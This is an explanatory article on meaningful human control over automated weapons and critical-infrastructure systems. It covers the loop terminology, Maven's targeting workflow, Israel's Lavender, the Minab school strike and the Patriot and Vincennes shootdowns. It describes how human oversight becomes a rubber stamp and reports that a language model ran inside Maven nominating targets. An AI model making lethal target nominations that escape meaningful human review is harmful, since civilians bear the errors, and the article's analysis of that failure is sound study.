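# Human-machine teaming and meaningful human control in military operations and critical infrastructure

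## Human roles in automated systems and where the idea of meaningful control came from

In human-machine teaming, people and automated systems divide a task and depend on each other's output. Armed forces use it to find and attack targets, and operators of power grids, nuclear plants, water systems and air traffic control use it to keep a physical process within safe limits. Usually a person either approves what the machine proposes or watches it act and can stop it. Meaningful human control also requires that the person have enough time, information, understanding and authority to determine the outcome and answer for it. The phrase dates from 2013, and governments, campaigners and engineers still disagree about the exact conditions.

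Automated systems are already in use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes Ukraine's use of autonomous drones against Russia's invasion and mentions reports that the US used AI-based target selection in its air strikes on Iran. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes software that can give control-room staff real-time recommendations to help them decide faster.

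### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human roles in automated systems come from control engineering, where a loop is the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves the specific action. Homing weapons work this way. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, trace these weapons back to the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War. After the submarine's crew had picked a ship, the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of the ship's propeller.

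In a power grid, the operator who uses GridOptions has the same role. GridOptions is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data and recommends an action but leaves the operator to decide on it and carry it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) presents it as one of the first AI-based tools in a transmission control room. The tool recommends remedies for congestion up to 24 hours ahead. Congestion occurs when lines would carry too much power without intervention. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) specifies that the remedies are topological, so the operator reroutes power by switching lines and connections.

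With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot air defences have such modes because a barrage of missiles can arrive faster than a crew could approve each shot. Automatic generation control is a close equivalent on the power grid. Every few seconds, a computer signals power stations to raise or lower their output so that supply matches demand, while a dispatcher watches and can suspend the signals.

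When humans are out of the loop, no one can approve or stop the specific action. Israel's Harpy flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives on an enemy radar when it finds one, and the people who launched it do not know which radar that will be. A protective relay on a transmission line also acts without a human in the loop. It detects a short circuit and opens a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second, too fast for an operator to intervene.

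A label of this kind only makes sense for a particular task. The homing missile has a human in the loop for the choice of target but not for the last part of its flight. The label also doesn't measure sophistication or danger. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a mine and a toaster both use very simple switches and run without a human once someone has activated them.

The labels do not describe how well the person decides. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) illustrate this in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a second paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, with an example they credit to the philosopher Peter Asaro. Someone sits in a room with orders to press a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person is in the loop because the weapon cannot fire without the press, but decides nothing. A fighter pilot who fires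 at an aircraft too far away to see also acts on signals from a machine, and an observer who saw only the button presses could not tell the two cases apart. But the pilot combines those signals with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the overall situation to judge whether the shot is lawful.

Supervision is useful, but it too gives people less control than the phrase "can stop it" suggests. Scharre and Horowitz accept that air-defence engagements are so short that the crew may be unable to prevent a wrong shot, though they can shut the system down before it fires again.

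Giving a task to a machine can increase human control, so the labels do not form a scale from more control to less. Precision guidance handed a task to the machine and gave commanders more control over what they hit. They could aim at one building, or one floor of it, where earlier air forces had bombed whole cities.

Public support seems to depend on the degree of automation. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Their questions varied lethality and automation but not the working conditions of the person in the loop, so the survey cannot show whether the public would accept an approver who had ten seconds to decide and no picture of the target.

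### Four functions, automated to different degrees

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can make each function anything from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have a different level of automation for each.

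The model has ten levels for the choosing function, which build on a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ in how much the person learns afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person.

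"In the loop" covers everything up to level 5, and level 6 is one form of "on the loop". If the operator is distracted, the machine takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

In Scharre and Horowitz's example of a pilot attacking a distant aircraft, radar acquires the information with almost no human involvement, and a computer does much of the analysis and presents a potential target. The pilot has no image of the aircraft and judges the target by its altitude, its airspeed and the signals of an electronic system for telling friend from foe. The pilot alone decides whether to fire. The missile then carries out the action, and in one mode it has no data on the particular aircraft. It flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and looks for anything that matches its parameters, so the pilot has to make sure beforehand that nothing else will be in its view. "Human in the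 loop" accurately describes the decision to fire, but it is a poor description of how the information is acquired, how it is analyzed and how the attack is carried out. If the computer has mistaken an airliner for a bomber, the pilot may approve the error in good faith.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) describes an example from grid software, a program that searches for better grid configurations and tests them against static limits, roughly whether equipment stays within its ratings when a component fails. The program skips the checks on dynamic stability and short circuits because running them all would take too much computation, so operators must make them where necessary. Belgian operators try to find a solution in under 30 minutes. The person who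 approves a proposal may therefore also have to finish the analysis in whatever time remains after the search.

### Teams and tools

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies expert committee's report on military uses of AI, counts an AI system as part of a team only if it has a degree of autonomy in carrying out its part, and if it and the people rely on each other to reach a common goal. The report gives the example of an infantry soldier, who may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are not the soldier's teammates. An air-defence crew and its computer would qualify as a team because the crew sets the rules and the mode, the computer tracks and fires, and neither could defend the ship alone. The committee's definition also excludes some all-human groups, such as people who each report separately to an officer and receive separate orders.

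The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling machines "teammates". He argues that the word will lead users to expect more than designers can deliver, and that a word such as "supertool" would make it clear that the machine serves the person who controls it. The committee replied that armed forces have long worked with animals, and that being on a team does not imply equal authority. This is a sound defence of the definition, but it does not really address Shneiderman's concern about what operators will come to believe about the machine, since few of them will have read the definition.

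The committee also judged that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being effective teammates. It believed a human-AI team will outperform people or machines alone only if the people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input and exert control in time. These conditions are expert judgment, not directly supported by any experiment, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that adding a person to a machine must help.

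### Three duties in the law of war

The quality of the decision has particular legal importance for weapons. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, whatever its degree of autonomy, and three of its rules are most relevant here.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Appearance is often not enough to tell them apart. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection while doing so, and a school may become a military objective if troops fire from its roof.

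Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Attacking a bridge may be lawful at night but unlawful while a bus is crossing it. No formula converts civilian harm into military advantage. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons policy and law, observes that nobody can explain where the tipping point lies, so the commander has to make a moral judgment.

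The duty to take precautions requires the attacker to do what is feasible to spare civilians, which includes checking the target, choosing the weapon and timing with care, warning people where circumstances allow, and calling off the attack if the facts change. Precautions that are feasible for a staff with two days to plan may be impossible for a crew under fire.

A 2011 British Ministry of Defence doctrine note held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire on the basis of its own sensors, provided that its control system "appropriately assessed" the legal principles, but predicted that this would be very hard to achieve. Article 36, by contrast, argued that questions of distinction and proportionality have no definite solution for better software to find, because the law gets its force from people who could break the rules but choose to follow them.

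The two sides disagree less about simple settings. Ship-mounted anti-missile guns already fire automatically, and the argument that they are lawful depends on the operator understanding the sensor and controlling where and for how long it runs. A person can therefore make a judgment in advance, as an engineer does when setting a protective relay. Problems arise when the circumstances at the moment of firing may differ from those the person had in mind.

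### How the phrase arose and spread

Article 36's paper also introduced the term "meaningful human control". In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be "under human control". Article 36 compared this assurance with the 2011 doctrine note and concluded that the phrase excluded very little, since even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human who set some parameters of its mission. It added "meaningful" to close that gap. The group asked for such control over individual attacks, so that one decision could not cover several attacks that each needed a fresh look at the target and its surroundings. At a minimum, it called for adequate information, a positive action by a human to start the attack, and accountability for the result.

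The words "human control" are older than the phrase "meaningful human control". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, traces the idea to a 2010 statement by a group of robot arms control experts and the words to the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. It credits Article 36 with the full phrase. Others soon used similar language, including Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, who told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that people should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*.

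In May 2014 governments met at the UN to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (broadly, weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening), and many of them welcomed the concept of meaningful human control as a basis for discussion. UNIDIR noticed that speakers were already dropping "over individual attacks" from the phrase, so it was unclear whether they meant control over each attack, over the weapon system or over some of its functions.

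Commentators disagreed about whether the term's vagueness mattered. Horowitz and Scharre feared a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that would appear to resolve the issue without doing so. UNIDIR was less concerned, since the law of war already contains terms such as "unnecessary suffering" that no treaty defines. Article 36 (2016) later reduced the requirement to two premises: that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without awareness, does not provide the control required. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to delegates at the UN talks, made the absence of such control part of its definition of a fully autonomous weapon.

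States have endorsed the principle that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, note that the consensus goes no further. The phrase "meaningful human control" is now also used outside weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, apply it to self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, and still find no universally accepted definition.

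The essay *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* argues that the debate is really about how to allocate roles between humans and machines. If so, the four functions should be part of the debate, because the power to choose means little if a person has no control over the information and analysis behind the choice.

Weapons officers and grid operators both need information, time, attention and authority to make a decision rather than act on reflex. Suppose an operator must press a button while a light is on. A picture of the target gives the operator something to judge by, but it is no use if the light stays on for only one second. Even with a minute, the operator may press without looking after a hundred correct signals in a row. An operator who looks and sees that the target is wrong still has no control if the orders or the machine's design leave no way to refuse.

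## Approving targets proposed by AI

In current targeting systems, software prompts a person to act and also supplies much of the information that person uses to judge the prompt. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the US armed forces use to find targets and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir soon took its place, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user orders each strike, so a human is in the loop.

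### From sensor data to a strike

The workflow starts with data. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 sources in 2024. Maven shows the data on one map, and a user can switch between sensors and choose which algorithms to run. Analysts previously had to consult several disconnected systems and even carry printouts between terminals. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that his people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. But Maven's map may not show how old an entry is, and it omits records from systems that nobody has connected.

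Computer-vision models then nominate targets by scanning satellite images and drone video. The user sees a yellow box around each object the models flag and can accept or reject its label. Objects without a box are easier to miss, because the armed forces adopted the software when they had more video than analysts could watch. The boxes can also be wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* as reporting that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain, and at times below 10%. The models have improved a good deal since then, but conditions continued to affect them. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), soldiers said they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed.

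Software can correctly detect a vehicle without identifying the people in it, so a correct detection can still lead to the wrong target. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven flagged a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) writes that the attack killed two men. A third, who lost an arm, said they were labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

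Maven has also used a language model, Anthropic's Claude. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. An analyst can quickly compare a yellow box with the image beneath it, but to check a pattern, the analyst would have to go back to the detections behind it.

Analysts are responsible for validating the targets the software proposes, a step CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. They can reject a target or ask for more intelligence. If they only recheck the image the model used, they will catch only the errors visible in that image. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that these systems chain several algorithms together, so each one builds on the flaws of the one before.

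The staff then narrow the candidates to lawful targets and rank them, and Maven passes the request up the chain of command. A military lawyer and a commander typically review the target's file, and they can refuse the attack, postpone it or set conditions on it. But they apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to the facts in the file. If it describes a school as part of a naval base, they will approve the wrong building even if their legal analysis is careful.

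Once someone has approved a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. In the public demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, and can pick any of them. Those criteria help the attacker strike quickly but do not show which option would do the least harm to people nearby, so the user has to consider that separately.

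Finally, people review the result. The user can watch the strike through the same sensors, and the armed forces then carry out a battle damage assessment. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes its three stages. The first two cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. A missile can pass the first test by hitting a building that was wrongly chosen as the target, so the later stages matter most for learning from a mistake.

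### Fewer staff and faster strikes

Probasco, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied how the army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With about 20 people, the corps performed as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the Iraq war that began in 2003. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in US military history. An officer of the corps told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, that passing on a target now takes under a minute.

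Army leaders want to increase the pace to a thousand decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. At that pace, a 20-person cell, which the corps has demonstrated in exercises, would have about 72 seconds of one person's time per decision.

Even that result is limited evidence. The exercises progress from simulations to live fire at practice targets, where a mistaken identification kills nobody. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but the exercise it cites measured speed and staffing. Finding out how many wrong targets the smaller cell approves would require a different test, with decoys and civilians mixed in among the targets.

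A commander can use the time saved to have staff examine each target for longer or process more targets. An anonymous official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. In Iran, at least, the armed forces used much of that gain to strike more targets.

### Israel's Lavender system

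In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described a much less thorough human check. Their sources, anonymous Israeli intelligence officials, said the army used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover cites a Guardian report that Lavender identified 37,000 of these suspected members.

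According to the passage of the investigation reproduced by Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to examine the raw intelligence or look in any depth at why the system had chosen someone. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. They knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

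Checking a target's sex catches a woman whom the system has marked by mistake, but misses the harder case of a man who has nothing to do with the fighting. If the 10% error rate applied evenly to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them would have been errors, and the check would have passed every man among them. Unlike the vehicles that Maven boxes on a screen, membership of an armed group is not visible in a picture, so an officer has to examine the underlying intelligence to judge it.

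The Israeli military rejects this account. Nover reports that the military did not deny that Lavender exists, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it maintains that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Both accounts could technically be true, since an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has made a decision. The two sides disagree about how much the officer examined before approving it. The public has only the testimony of anonymous insiders about one phase of the war and a general denial from the army. It has no records of individual approvals to check either against.

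### The war on Iran and the Minab school

The United States and Israel began a large-scale attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But in a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) referred to preselected lists of targets for the opening strikes. If planners had drawn up many of the targets in advance, the number of first-day strikes does not show how many targets the software originally proposed.

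That morning at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 deaths, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The school had announced it was closing because of the war, but many parents had not yet arrived to collect their children.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. US forces were attacking an adjacent base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which had once included the school building. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images from 2013 show the base and the school in one compound, but images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate school entrance. An image from December 2025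 shows people apparently playing in the yard.

CNN reported in July that the databases carried clear warnings that users had to update the information on Iranian targets before relying on it. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a summary of the story by China's state news agency Xinhua, identified them as the Modernized Integrated Database and its machine-assisted counterpart, MARS. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were part of the platform on which staff develop targets. Pentagon leaders were pressing subordinates for targets, and staff spent their limited time on those that posed the most direct threat, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority targets, including the site in Minab, went unchecked. Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

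The Los Angeles Times also reported, according to The Decoder, that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike and written a note, but the people who prepared the attack missed it because their systems did not share data. Kaine's letter dates the analyst's concerns to as early as 2019.

The difference between these accounts matters for human control. The people who missed the note might have seen it if the software had been better connected, while the commanders who bypassed the warnings already knew that the data were old. Both may well have happened, since a general alert about stale records is different from a note about one building. But connecting the databases would have solved only the first problem.

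Several accounts say the software was not mainly to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that conclusion from its sources. It adds that a conscientious reviewer might have approved the target, because someone with outdated information who did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Lawfare blames the Defense Department's process for selecting targets, whether or not that process used AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) lists over-reliance on AI among the causes given in press reports, alongside old intelligence and ignored warnings.

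The companies have said little about the strike. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's model, Claude, runs inside Maven, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, it had played at Minab, according to The Next Web. He also said that a human makes the final decision, which describes how the system is supposed to work.

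The Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November, according to Newsweek, although a UN mission had by then cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress, and the command then held on to it. One US official told CNN that more time was needed to look into failures that went back years and involved several layers. Cohen's other sources said the Pentagon was in "damage control". It had completed the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week but had not ordered the third by early July, an omission they called unprecedented for a strike of this importance. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported renewed pressure from Congress in mid-July. President Trump doubted that a conclusive report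 would ever be possible.

### What is known about the human check

There is firm public evidence that US forces used Maven in the campaign and struck targets at a very high rate, and that missiles destroyed a school next to a military site. Most of the officials and other insiders who attribute the school's destruction to old data and bypassed warnings are anonymous, but several news organisations independently reached the same core finding, and it fits the satellite images.

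Much less is public about the approval itself. The Pentagon has not disclosed who approved the Minab target or when, what Maven displayed, or how long anyone looked at it. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final call. He is probably right, given how the system works, but his belief does not show what that person did. The claim that reviewers trusted the target because software had presented it is also an inference. Experiments have found such deference in other settings, but the published accounts of Minab point at least as strongly to haste by commanders.

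Poor records may leave some of these questions permanently unanswered. When Airwars and The Independent asked about an earlier deadly airstrike, a US military spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from their joint investigation, appears to have found the first case in which the US military acknowledged killing a civilian with AI's assistance. If the armed forces do not log which targets came from software, they cannot compare its errors with those of their analysts, and investigators cannot tell whether the person who approved a target examined the evidence.

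### Whether such systems can reduce civilian harm

Supporters of these systems point out that people also kill civilians by mistake. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) analysed thousands of incidents from about fifteen years of fighting in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find out how civilians came to be harmed. In one, a pilot mistook a location with civilians and friendly troops for the site of a reported threat and attacked it. Software that compared the pilot's aim point with the known positions of troops and civilians could have raised an alarm. This kind of AI checks a human's choice of target rather than producing more targets.

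The Minab strike also supports using AI to check targets. Comparing satellite images from different years is repetitive work suited to a computer, and a program that flagged a new wall and entrance could have sent the file back to an analyst. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Whether this will help depends partly on what happens after an alert. The databases had already raised one before the strike, but commanders could ignore it. A system that blocked a target's release until someone had updated its record would be harder to bypass, but it would slow the process.

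These arguments show how AI could prevent harm, but there is little evidence that it has, and the best-known figures suggest the opposite. Maven's computer vision arrived in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny reports that Airwars documented 64 strikes it attributed to US forces and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before that, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. The increase in strikes alone would not explain the rise in deaths, because the share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from about one in seven to more than one in five.

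Maven may not have caused the higher civilian toll. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Any of these changes could have raised the toll without AI. Palantir calls its technology critical to the protection of civilians, while Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A fair test would compare similar strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the number of US strikes that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified.

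## Supervising weapons that can fire on their own

An air-defence crew supervising an automatic weapon may have less than a minute to stop a shot, whereas an analyst checking a target in Maven can send it back for more intelligence. The crew therefore makes its main decisions before the attack, by choosing the system's mode, the zone it defends and the criteria for treating a radar track (the system's running record of one moving object) as hostile. The system then detects and classifies objects and engages those that meet the criteria, unless the supervisor vetoes the shot.

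Patriot, the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) criticises the automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing because it gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

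Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, traces its automatic logic to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, the risk of a wrong shot hardly mattered. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where objects are much easier to confuse, and when it entered service in 1984 the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. The guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a crew to do by hand. Hawley thinks the Army then came to trust automatic mode too much, while cutting its operators' training and experience.

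US warships have Aegis, which combines long-range radar, displays and missiles and can track many objects at once. Many also carry Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for missiles that get past the other defences. Once the crew switches Phalanx to automatic, it fires at nearby objects whose speed and course match those of an incoming missile. Phalanx has a narrower job than Patriot or Aegis, so a crew can better predict what it might hit.

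### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They sent a query through the friend-or-foe system, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

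According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the missile battery's crew had followed their rules of engagement. Its computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world and were so broad that the descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for one of the friend-or-foe modes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

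Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that a system in automatic mode could not fire until someone had taken a second look. In April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only for the batteries to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley explains that the interceptor's seeker searched for a missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

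The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all taken the jet for an Iraqi missile. If they were all looking at the same false track, their agreement added no evidence that it was one. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch, a criticism Hawley attributes to hindsight.

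The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because crews often have no time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming. Luckily, no more missiles came.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, an error rate of one in a million would cause two shootings. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft,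 so the error rate can be very low per sighting but high per engagement.

The board found that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". The largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control, and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

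More control helps only if operators have the skill to use it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had eroded officers' ability to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not go as expected.

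### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes misread data from the ship's Aegis system and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, killing 290 people (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data.

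The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. An operator picked up a friend-or-foe signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because the operator had to move the zone he was querying by hand to follow the target. A petty officer then reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although his own display showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed this report on without checking the display in front of him.

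Just over seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he decided, and General George Crist, head of US Central Command, put Rogers's real decision window at less than a minute. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but chose to wait because the ship had picked up no electronic emissions to confirm that the aircraft was a fighter. Once it was within ten miles, he believed he could wait no longer.

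Medical experts suggested that the false reports might be due to "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure an attack is coming may reject data that do not fit. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been decisive, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this unlikely because the aircraft was closing on the ship and had not answered warnings. Both men were judging their own armed forces, but the finding that the aircraft was climbing is reliable because it comes from the ship's recordings.

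### Adding or removing the person

People were already involved in both Patriot shootings, although those cases seem to support adding a person, just as the Vincennes case seems to support removing one. A crew decided to fire at the Tornado, and the F/A-18 was shot down under an arrangement that commanders had introduced to give people a second look. A person who sees only the computer's symbol can do little except agree with it. A wider air picture might have led the crew that fired at the Tornado to doubt the symbol, and a less hurried firing doctrine would have given them time to do so.

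Accurate altitude data would not have made it safe to let Aegis decide whether to fire on Flight 655. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. If it had fired automatically at any unidentified aircraft that approached from a military airfield and ignored warnings, it would have hit the airliner too. A rule that spared climbing aircraft might have saved the passengers, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand. Crowe proposed showing on the ship's large displays whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which would have made the correct data harder to miss.

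In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistook two US Navy F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis in Yemen. It shot one down, forcing the two crew to eject, and narrowly missed the other. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the Navy's investigation, which found that the friend-or-foe system was not working and that the sailors on duty did not know it. The ship's crew also ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The investigators still held the captain responsible, because the information available to him as a whole did not justify the shot.

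### When the link to the operator fails

A supervisor can only stop a weapon that still receives commands. A drone pilot depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam, so someone has to decide in advance what the drone will do when the signal drops. If it aborts, jamming is an easy defence against it, but if it carries on, the supervisor cannot stop it.

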